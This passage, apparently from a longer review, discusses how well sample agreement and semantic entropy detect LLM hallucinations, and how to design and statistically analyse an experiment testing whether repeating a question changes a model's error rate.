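where p_c is the share of answers in group c, and the sum runs over all the groups. For example, Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that was asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes named KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. If six of ten answers named the first and four the second, the entropy would be −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67.

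| Meanings of the ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All the same | 0 |
| Nine the same, one different | 0.33 |
| Six of one, four of another | 0.67 |
| Five meanings, two answers each | 1.61 |
| All different | 2.30 |

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time on average. Guessing would do so 50% of the time, and an entropy that treated every wording as a different answer did so 69% of the time. A program can use semantic entropy to withhold doubtful answers, which lowers the error rate of the answers it gives.

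The method can group answers incorrectly. In one case, a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The method treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer as a hallucination.

### How well agreement predicts accuracy

Drawing more answers makes it possible to measure agreement more precisely. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They asked models each question 100 times at a temperature of 1 and graded the most frequent answer. In every model, the more often that answer appeared, the more likely it was to be right. For o1-preview, a 2024 model, the answer's frequency roughly matched its accuracy, so an answer that appeared in 60 of 100 draws was right about 60% of the time.

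The match was less close for the other models, including GPT-4o, which may be partly because of how the team chose the questions. They kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models, usually versions of GPT-4, had answered it wrongly. This favours questions that such models persistently get wrong, which lowers the accuracy of their most frequent answers.

In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) found a similar relationship in law. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 100 everyday legal problems, such as a landlord keeping a deposit, as if each had happened in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They drew ten answers for each of the 900 combinations of model, problem and city, and lawyers checked the most frequent answer in each set. About 54% of the checked answers misstated the law they cited, including 36% with major errors.

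The hallucination rate tended to fall as more of the ten draws matched. The correlation was −0.89 for all errors and −0.94 for major ones, where −1 would mean that the rate fell at every step. But these figures seem to be based on the average rate at each of at most ten levels of agreement, not on the 900 individual answers. If the rate fell steadily from 60% when no draws matched to 50% when all ten did, the correlation would be −1, but a user would learn very little from agreement. For GPT-4o alone, the correlation was only −0.60.

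Curran and colleagues also counted two answers as matching only if they were identical, so a harmless rewording counted as disagreement, and longer answers had more chances to differ. They used a temperature of zero, so most of the variation probably came from the providers' servers. The lawyers graded only the most frequent answer, so we can't tell from the results whether choosing it was better than asking once.

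### Wrong answers that agree

None of these methods can detect an error that the model repeats every time. If all ten answers give the same wrong date, the semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be if they were all correct.

Suppose a model has learned the right answer to 70 of 100 questions and a wrong answer to another 10, and guesses on the remaining 20. It gives each learned answer on 95% of draws, and everything else it says is wrong and never repeated. Asking each question once produces an average of 33.5 errors. If a user asks each question twice and keeps only the answers that match, about 72 remain, of which 9 (12.5%) are wrong. If the user asks ten times and requires all ten answers to match, about 48 remain, and 12.5% of them are still wrong. Two matching answers are enough to remove the guesses, but requiring more doesn't separate the wrong answers the model has learned from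 the right ones.

The invented package names that returned in all ten reruns were errors of this kind. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy is not designed to catch them. They tested models such as Llama 2, and these errors seem to make up a large share of newer models' hallucinations, at least on some tasks. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.4, on seven sets of questions. Among the questions that produced hallucinations, 39% to 99% had the same meaning in every sampled answer, depending on the set. For GPT-5.4, the standard version of semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62, so on several sets it was no better than guessing.

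Some of this apparent agreement may come from how Pawar and colleagues grouped the answers. They used a numerical measure of similarity, which may treat two long answers as the same even if they give different figures. The 99% comes from summaries of financial texts, where this could easily happen. On that set, a version that measures degrees of similarity instead of sorting answers into groups scored 0.75 for GPT-5.4, while the standard version scored 0.49. The summaries must therefore have differed in ways that the grouping missed.

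Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, tested whether hallucination detectors pick up errors or inconsistency. They gave 16 open models multiple-choice questions in several versions, such as with the options reordered. They called an answer consistent if two randomly chosen versions had at least an 80% chance of producing the same choice. They compared the scores from four detectors, one based on SelfCheckGPT, on three sets of questions. The scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of 12 comparisons, but between right and wrong answers in only six.

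TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, was the only set on which no detector distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Most of the models' errors there were consistent, so a method based on disagreement should fail.

Ganesh and colleagues conclude that such methods "detect consistency, not correctness". This is a little too strong, since half of the comparisons showed a difference between right and wrong answers. However, the tests show only whether a difference was detectable, not how useful it would be for judging a particular answer. The models were also fairly old, and changing a prompt differs from sampling the same prompt again.

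In one of their examples, two versions of Llama 3 gave the same wrong answer to a question about treating a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. When the researchers reordered the options, one model changed its answer, which would have warned anyone repeating the question that the model was unreliable. The other chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy, every time.

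## How to design a test that separates repetition from variance

The grammar experiments may have mixed the effect of repetition with the effect of a shared conversation. The lung study and the cancer biology exam mixed it with the passing of time. A better experiment would control what the model sees before each repeat and start different questions at different times.

The hypothesis is that the per-answer error rate changes with the repetition number. The experimenters should test for a change in either direction, because accuracy sometimes seemed to improve with repetition in earlier studies. They ask each question ten times, preferably choosing questions with answers a program can check, such as dates, package names and multiple-choice options.

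### Four versions of the same ten repeats

Each question goes through four versions of the experiment, called arms, which differ only in what comes before the question.

| Arm | What the model sees before the tenth draw |
|---|---|
| Fresh contexts | Nothing |
| Own answers | The same question nine times, each followed by the model's answer |
| Unrelated text | Nine exchanges on other subjects, of the same total length |
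| Correct answers | The same question nine times, each followed by a right answer that the experimenters planted |

In the correct-answers arm, the experimenters replace each answer with a correct one before they ask again. In the unrelated-text arm, each conversation contains the test question only once, so they build ten conversations per question, with zero to nine unrelated exchanges before the question. The first draw uses the same prompt in all four arms, so if the error rates on first draws differ by more than chance, the software probably has a fault.

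Sampling alone can't produce a trend in fresh contexts, so a trend in this arm points to memory, caching or drift in the service. The pattern may help to distinguish them. A cache would mostly affect the second draw, while drift would also affect questions asked for the first time that day.

Comparing the unrelated-text arm with fresh contexts isolates the effect of a longer conversation. Comparing the own-answers arm with the unrelated-text arm shows what the repeated question and earlier answers add beyond the effect of length. The unrelated-text arm is needed because extra text can change a model's output regardless of its topic. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) describes research in which small models repaired faulty programs just as well after an empty notice as after real error messages. Without the empty notice, the researchers could easily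 have attributed the repairs to the information in the error messages.

The unrelated-text arm should use the same questions as the other arms, since the effect of extra text may depend on the task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which also used irrelevant text as a control, found that inserted blocks of text disrupted a running count far more than they disrupted the processing of each step.

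Comparing the own-answers arm with the correct-answers arm isolates the effect of the earlier answers' content. If a model mostly copies its earlier answers, its errors will persist in the own-answers arm and nearly disappear in the correct-answers arm. If it still makes errors with nine correct answers in its context, copying can't be the cause. It may be treating the repeated request as a sign that the earlier answers were wrong. A fifth arm with planted wrong answers could measure how much old errors cause new ones, as Sinha and colleagues did with running totals.

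### Order, time and settings

The repetition number has to match the order in which the model ran the prompts. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 99 programming problems five times on each of 16 models. They submitted the requests in batches, and the providers processed each batch in an unknown order, so "run 5" was not necessarily the last to run. To test for a repetition effect, experimenters must wait for each answer before sending the next request, and record the time of each request and answer.

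Researchers should choose a random starting time for each question in each arm, spread over perhaps two weeks, and finish its ten draws within an hour. First draws, tenth draws and all those between will then be spread across the same two weeks, so if the provider updates the model on the sixth day, the update will affect all repetition numbers about equally. This schedule tests repeats in quick succession. Testing daily repeats would require longer series with the same staggered starts.

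A model name ending in "latest" can refer to different versions at different times. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used such a name in its main runs without recording which version answered. A separate check on the same day recorded the version for 2,250 requests and found only one version. The experimenters can avoid this uncertainty by requesting a fixed version and saving the version named in every reply.

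*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also recommends recording the provider and all settings. The same model can have materially different capabilities on different providers, for example because one uses a compressed version.

The temperature should stay at the value that users normally get. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering it to reduce noise. The paper gives an example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 100%. At a temperature of zero, the model is always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the rest. This removes the randomness within questions but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4. In a test of repetition, lowering the temperature also makes the ten answers nearly identical, so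 a trend would be hard to detect.

The experimenters should not reuse a random seed either, because that could make all ten draws identical. Reusing a seed also would not reliably remove the noise. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) point out in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* that some models give varying answers even with a fixed seed and a temperature of zero.

Where possible, the main test should run without stored answers or account memory. Sarkar (2026) disabled caching when sending identical requests to eight open models in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*. The paper recommends publishing the raw outputs and the date of measurement. A second fresh-context run through an ordinary user account with memory on would show what memory adds.

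Software that automatically resends failed requests can also add repeats that the experimenters haven't counted, because a request can time out after reaching the provider. Experimenters should therefore log every attempt.

### Grading without knowing the repetition number

Graders who know they are reading a tenth answer may look harder for mistakes. The experimenters should give every answer its own random code and mix the answers from all arms and repetition numbers before grading. Mixing also protects against graders becoming stricter or more lenient over time, which may have happened in the lung study.

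The codes on the answers must not follow a pattern that graders could learn. In Dinç, Akay and Ates (2026), *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia*, doctors rated the answers of three chatbots under the letters A, B and C. Each letter stood for the same chatbot on all 40 questions, so the doctors could have learned to recognise a chatbot's style. In a repetition test, phrases such as "as I said above" would reveal that an answer came later in a conversation, so experimenters can show human graders only the extracted answer.

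When language models are used as graders, their verdicts also vary. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a model called Luna judged 82 items twice and gave the same verdict on 71 of them. Fixing the grader's version doesn't eliminate this variation. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran comparisons between models ten times with each grader, and with Gemini as the grader, one conclusion held in only six of the ten reruns. Taking the majority of several verdicts helps, although *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found diminishing returns beyond about 20 verdicts.

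If a grader's mistakes don't depend on the repetition number, they can shrink a trend but can't create one. Suppose a grader catches 90% of wrong answers and also marks 5% of right answers as wrong. If the true error rate rises from 20% to 23%, the recorded rate rises from 22% to 24.6%, so the 3-point increase is recorded as about 2.6 points.

A grader whose mistakes change with the repetition number can create a false trend. For example, a model may give right answers 80% of the time on every repetition, but its later answers may be shorter. If the grader therefore marks 8% of right answers as wrong instead of 5%, the recorded error rate rises by 2.4 points although the model is no worse. The experimenters should check a sample of the grades by hand, with equal numbers of first and tenth draws.

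### Answers that decline to answer

A reply of "I don't know" is neither right nor wrong. The experimenters should record right answers, wrong answers and refusals to answer separately, because repetition could change how often a model declines.

| Draw | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| Tenth | 66% | 24% | 10% | 27% |

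In this invented example, the per-answer error rate rises by four points. The share of all draws that are wrong also rises, and more than half of that rise comes from the model declining less often, since a 25% error rate on 90% of the questions would make 22.5% of all draws wrong. This share is the right main measure because users would receive more wrong answers whatever the cause. The other columns help explain why it changed.

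### Deciding in advance when to stop

Every question should get all ten draws in every arm, regardless of the answers. Repeating only the questions that a model first got wrong would produce the false increase seen in the invented log of coding prompts. The error rate can also change when a tool drops out partway and leaves answers missing, as OpenEvidence did in the librarians' test.

The experimenters also need to fix the number of questions before they see any results. If they check after each fifth of the data and stop as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, the chance of a false positive is about 14% instead of 5%. They can check early only if they plan the checks in advance and use stricter thresholds. The international guide describes it as best practice to preregister a study, which means writing down the approach before collecting data. The plan should also cover what happens if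 the provider withdraws the model halfway through.

### The regression

The main analysis extends the statistical model from the grammar experiments:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b·r + u_q + v_q·r + w_s

P is the chance that an answer is wrong, and r is the number of earlier draws, from 0 to 9. The average trend, b, is positive if errors become more common as r increases. As before, u_q is the random intercept for question q. The grammar analyses left out the random slope, v_q. The session effect, w_s, covers anything that made all answers better or worse at a particular time. The session effect can be separated from b only because the staggered starts put first and later draws in the same session.

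If a model gets a question wrong 20% of the time on the first draw, b = 0.02 multiplies the odds of an error by about 1.02 with each repeat, so the error rate reaches 23% by the tenth draw. The same b would hardly change the error rate on a question the model nearly always gets right. Experimenters should therefore also report the average change in percentage points across all questions.

The arms are compared by estimating a separate b for each and testing the differences. The question effects should also be specific to each arm, because the ten answers in one conversation depend on one another.

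Similar regressions are now fairly common in AI evaluation. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues propose them in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), published by NIST, the US standards agency. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows why the question term matters. In a comparison of six models on 1,497 questions, the standard error was 1.57 percentage points when the regression allowed only for differences between subjects, and 1.30 when it also included a term for each question.

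Prompt wording is another source of variance. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) includes separate terms for the question, the wording and the repeat. A repetition test can use several wordings to make its results more general, but each question must keep the same wording for all ten draws.

Treating the ten draws as unordered groups would waste information. *Responsible AI in Construction Safety* (2024) used an analysis of variance to check whether accuracy differed across five attempts at an exam. That test, like the lung study's, ignores the order of the attempts. With ten draws and enough questions for a trend test to detect a given rise 80% of the time, a test that ignores order would detect the same rise only about 44% of the time.

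As a simpler check, the experimenters fit a straight line to the ten outcomes for each question, average the slopes, and calculate the margin of error from how much the slopes vary between questions. This treats each question as one observation, so it allows for trends that differ between questions and for correlation between answers in the same conversation.

### When shuffling the order is a valid test

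A permutation test needs fewer assumptions than the regression. Suppose a model answers one question ten times and gets it wrong only on the last three draws. Three errors can fall among ten draws in 120 ways, so if order doesn't matter, the chance that all three come at the end is 1 in 120.

To apply this to the whole experiment, a program shuffles the repetition numbers within each question and recalculates the average slope, perhaps 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a slope at least as steep as the real one, in either direction. Shuffling within questions keeps each question's difficulty the same. A question with ten right answers or ten wrong ones adds nothing to the result because shuffling doesn't change its slope.

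The test is valid if, without a repetition effect, every order of a question's ten outcomes would be equally likely. Independent draws in fresh contexts meet this condition as long as the service stays stable for the hour. If the service got worse during that hour, the decline could look like a repetition effect.

In the own-answers arm, the condition fails even without a trend. A model with its earlier answers in context tends to repeat them, so five right answers followed by five wrong ones might be fairly common. Shuffling the answers would very rarely produce that sequence, so the p-value would be too small. Instead, the experimenters can randomly swap the slopes from the own-answers and unrelated-text arms for each question and check how often the average difference is as large as the real one. Because the starting times were random, this test is valid if what comes before the question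 makes no difference.

The permutation test and the regression also test slightly different hypotheses. The first tests whether order matters for any question, and the second tests whether the average trend across questions is zero. If errors rise on some questions and fall equally on others, order matters but the average error rate doesn't change.

### How to show that nothing changed

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that repetition has no effect, because a small experiment will usually produce one even if there is an effect. An equivalence test can support that conclusion. The experimenters choose the smallest change in the hallucination rate they would care about, such as three percentage points between the first and tenth draws, and test whether the data rule out both a rise and a fall of that size. At the usual 5% level, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the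 change lies entirely between −3 and 3 percentage points.

With about 600 questions, under the assumptions of the sample-size calculation below, the results might look like this:

| Estimated change | 90% range | 95% range | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 points | −1.2 to 2.2 | −1.5 to 2.5 | Any change is smaller than 3 points |
| +1.8 points | 0.1 to 3.5 | −0.2 to 3.8 | Undecided |
| +2.6 points | 0.9 to 4.3 | 0.6 to 4.6 | Errors became more common |

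The week-long experiment with lung questions would count as inconclusive by this standard, because the combined estimate for the six chatbots was compatible with a rise of more than three points. A much larger experiment could show that errors do rise, but by less than three points. Repetition would then have a real effect that is too small to matter much in practice.

### What happens when researchers ignore clustering

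Asking the same questions many times can make a small study look large. In *Performance of ChatGPT-4 as an Auxiliary Tool* (2025), Morales Morillo, Iturralde Fernández and colleagues put 30 questions about X-rays in orthodontics to ChatGPT-4, 30 times each. They opened a new chat for every answer and used two accounts at three times of day. Two experts graded the 900 answers without seeing each other's grades. They agreed on 860, and a third expert settled the other 40.

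ChatGPT-4 gave a fully correct answer 34.1% of the time. Morales Morillo and colleagues report a 95% interval of 31.0% to 37.2%, using a formula that treats the 900 answers as independent. But ChatGPT-4 got seven questions fully correct all 30 times and never got 14 others fully correct. After the first few answers to any of these 21 questions, further answers added almost no information about how ChatGPT-4 would do on other questions.

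The design effect measures how much this clustering increases the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of draws per question and ρ is the intraclass correlation. With 30 draws and an illustrative ρ of 0.7, it is 1 + 29 × 0.7, or about 21. This multiplies the margin of error by √21, or about 4.6, raising it from 3 percentage points to about 14. The published counts for each question imply a ρ of about 0.79 and a margin of about 15 points, so ChatGPT-4's accuracy on similar questions could be anywhere from about 19% to 49%.

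However, the published interval is too wide for someone who cares only about these 30 questions. The only uncertainty is then how ChatGPT-4's answers varied between repeats, which gives a margin of about 1.4 points. NIST's *New Report*, which announces the work by Keller and colleagues, calls accuracy on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on all similar questions "generalized accuracy."

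Zhou and colleagues found the same problem in their coding tests. Treating all runs as independent typically made the interval about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the 99 problems they used. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across 14 models, with a median of 0.74. It was about 0.75 for GPT-4's answers to the cancer biology exam.

Grouping the answers by question makes a trend easier to detect, because comparing each question's later answers with its earlier ones cancels out differences in difficulty between questions. An analysis that ignored the grouping would count those differences as noise and could miss a real trend.

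### How many questions the test needs

Suppose the experimenters want to detect a rise from 20% to 23% between the first and tenth draws. They want an 80% chance of finding it if it is real, and a 5% chance of a false positive. Miller's formula for comparing two models on the same questions also works for comparing two draws:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here n is the number of questions and δ is the rise, 0.03. The values of z for a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power are 1.96 and 0.84. The variance between draws of the same question is σ_A² for first draws and σ_B² for tenth draws. K_A and K_B are the numbers of first and tenth draws per question, both one in this design. ω² measures how much the rise differs between questions.

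An error rate of 20% has a total variance of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. With an intraclass correlation of 0.6, 60% of this lies between questions and cancels out, which leaves 0.064 for each draw. If the rise is the same for every question, ω² is zero, and

n = 2.8² × (0.064 + 0.064) / 0.03² ≈ 1,115

Using all ten draws reduces the number of questions needed. For a straight line fitted to ten points, the variance of the change from first to last is 9² × 0.064 / 82.5, or about 0.063. The 82.5 is the sum of the squared distances of the numbers 1 to 10 from their average. This variance is about half of 0.128, so about 550 questions are enough. An equivalence test with a margin of three points needs about 600 for an 80% chance of success when there is no effect.

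| Intraclass correlation | Questions needed, first and tenth draws only | Questions needed, trend over all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1,675 | 820 |
| 0.6 | 1,115 | 550 |
| 0.8 | 560 | 275 |

The experimenters can estimate the correlation in a pilot. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs on half of their problems were enough to estimate it to within about 0.1 on average.

Comparing only the first and tenth draws can still make sense if grading is expensive. The experimenters would have to generate ten answers to each of the 1,115 questions, or 11,150 in total, but grade only 2,230. For the trend test, they would have to generate and grade 5,500.

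The trend test works less well if the change isn't gradual. If the error rate jumped by three points at the second draw and then stayed there, a fitted straight line would rise by only about 1.5 points. The experimenters should also plan to compare the first draw with the average of the other nine. This comparison needs about 620 questions to detect such a jump.

Imperfect grading increases these numbers sharply. The grader described earlier catches 90% of errors and marks 5% of right answers as wrong. If that grader's mistakes are independent, the trend test would need about 1,200 questions instead of 550.

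Comparing the trends in two arms also takes more data, because both trends are noisy. If answers vary as much in both arms as they do in fresh contexts, detecting a three-point difference takes about 1,100 questions, or 44,000 answers per model across all four arms. Detecting a ten-point difference, which is closer to some of the falls that followed "Think again", would take about 100 questions.

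### Why more questions usually help more than more repeats

For an overall error rate, repeats soon stop being useful because they reduce only the noise within questions. In Miller's example, where questions are spread evenly across the range of difficulty, two answers per question cut the variance of the average by a third and four cut it by half, but even unlimited answers could cut it by no more than two thirds. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14%, whereas doubling the number of questions narrows it by 29%.

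Averaging more answers per question can help a great deal when comparing two models on the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that the noise from sampling answers is usually larger than the noise from choosing questions in these comparisons. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, comparing two models problem by problem reduces the smallest statistically significant difference from 11 percentage points to 8. Averaging many answers per problem as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

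A repetition trend is measured within each question, so running another series of ten draws on the same question can reduce the noise in the estimate. A series on a new question also reduces this noise, and it tests whether the trend holds beyond the original questions. For a fixed number of answers, adding new questions is therefore at least as good as running more series on the original ones.

Suppose the change from the first draw to the tenth has a standard deviation of 20 points across questions. The trend test then needs about 900 questions with one series each, for a total of 9,000 answers. With two series per question, it needs only about 620 questions but 12,400 answers. Using two series is better only if writing and checking questions costs much more than generating and grading answers.

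Longer series can be an exception. If errors rose at the same steady pace on every question through the 20th draw, about 70 questions with 20 draws each would be enough. If the rise stopped after the tenth draw, most of this advantage would disappear.

### Testing several models

The more models the experimenters test, the more likely they are to find a false trend in at least one. With ten models, no real effects and independent tests at a 5% significance threshold, the chance is about 40%. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and compared every pair. At least one of the six comparisons was significant in 19% of the simulations. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, reduced that to 4.2%.

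Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. With ten models, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10. If the p-value is below that threshold, it compares the next smallest with 0.05/9, and continues until a p-value is above its threshold. The trend test needs about 930 questions instead of 550 to keep an 80% chance of detecting a three-point rise in a given model at the strictest threshold.

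Each comparison between arms adds a test, so the experimenters should choose a few main tests in advance. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) did this, correcting only its primary tests for multiple comparisons and labelling the others exploratory. It used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results and is less strict than Holm's method.

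Testing each model for a trend would be more reliable than ranking the models by how quickly they get worse. Sarkar ranked eight models by how consistently they answered identical requests, then recalculated the ranking many times with randomly resampled prompts. The least consistent model kept its place in 99% of the recalculations, but the middle four did so in only 27% to 48%.
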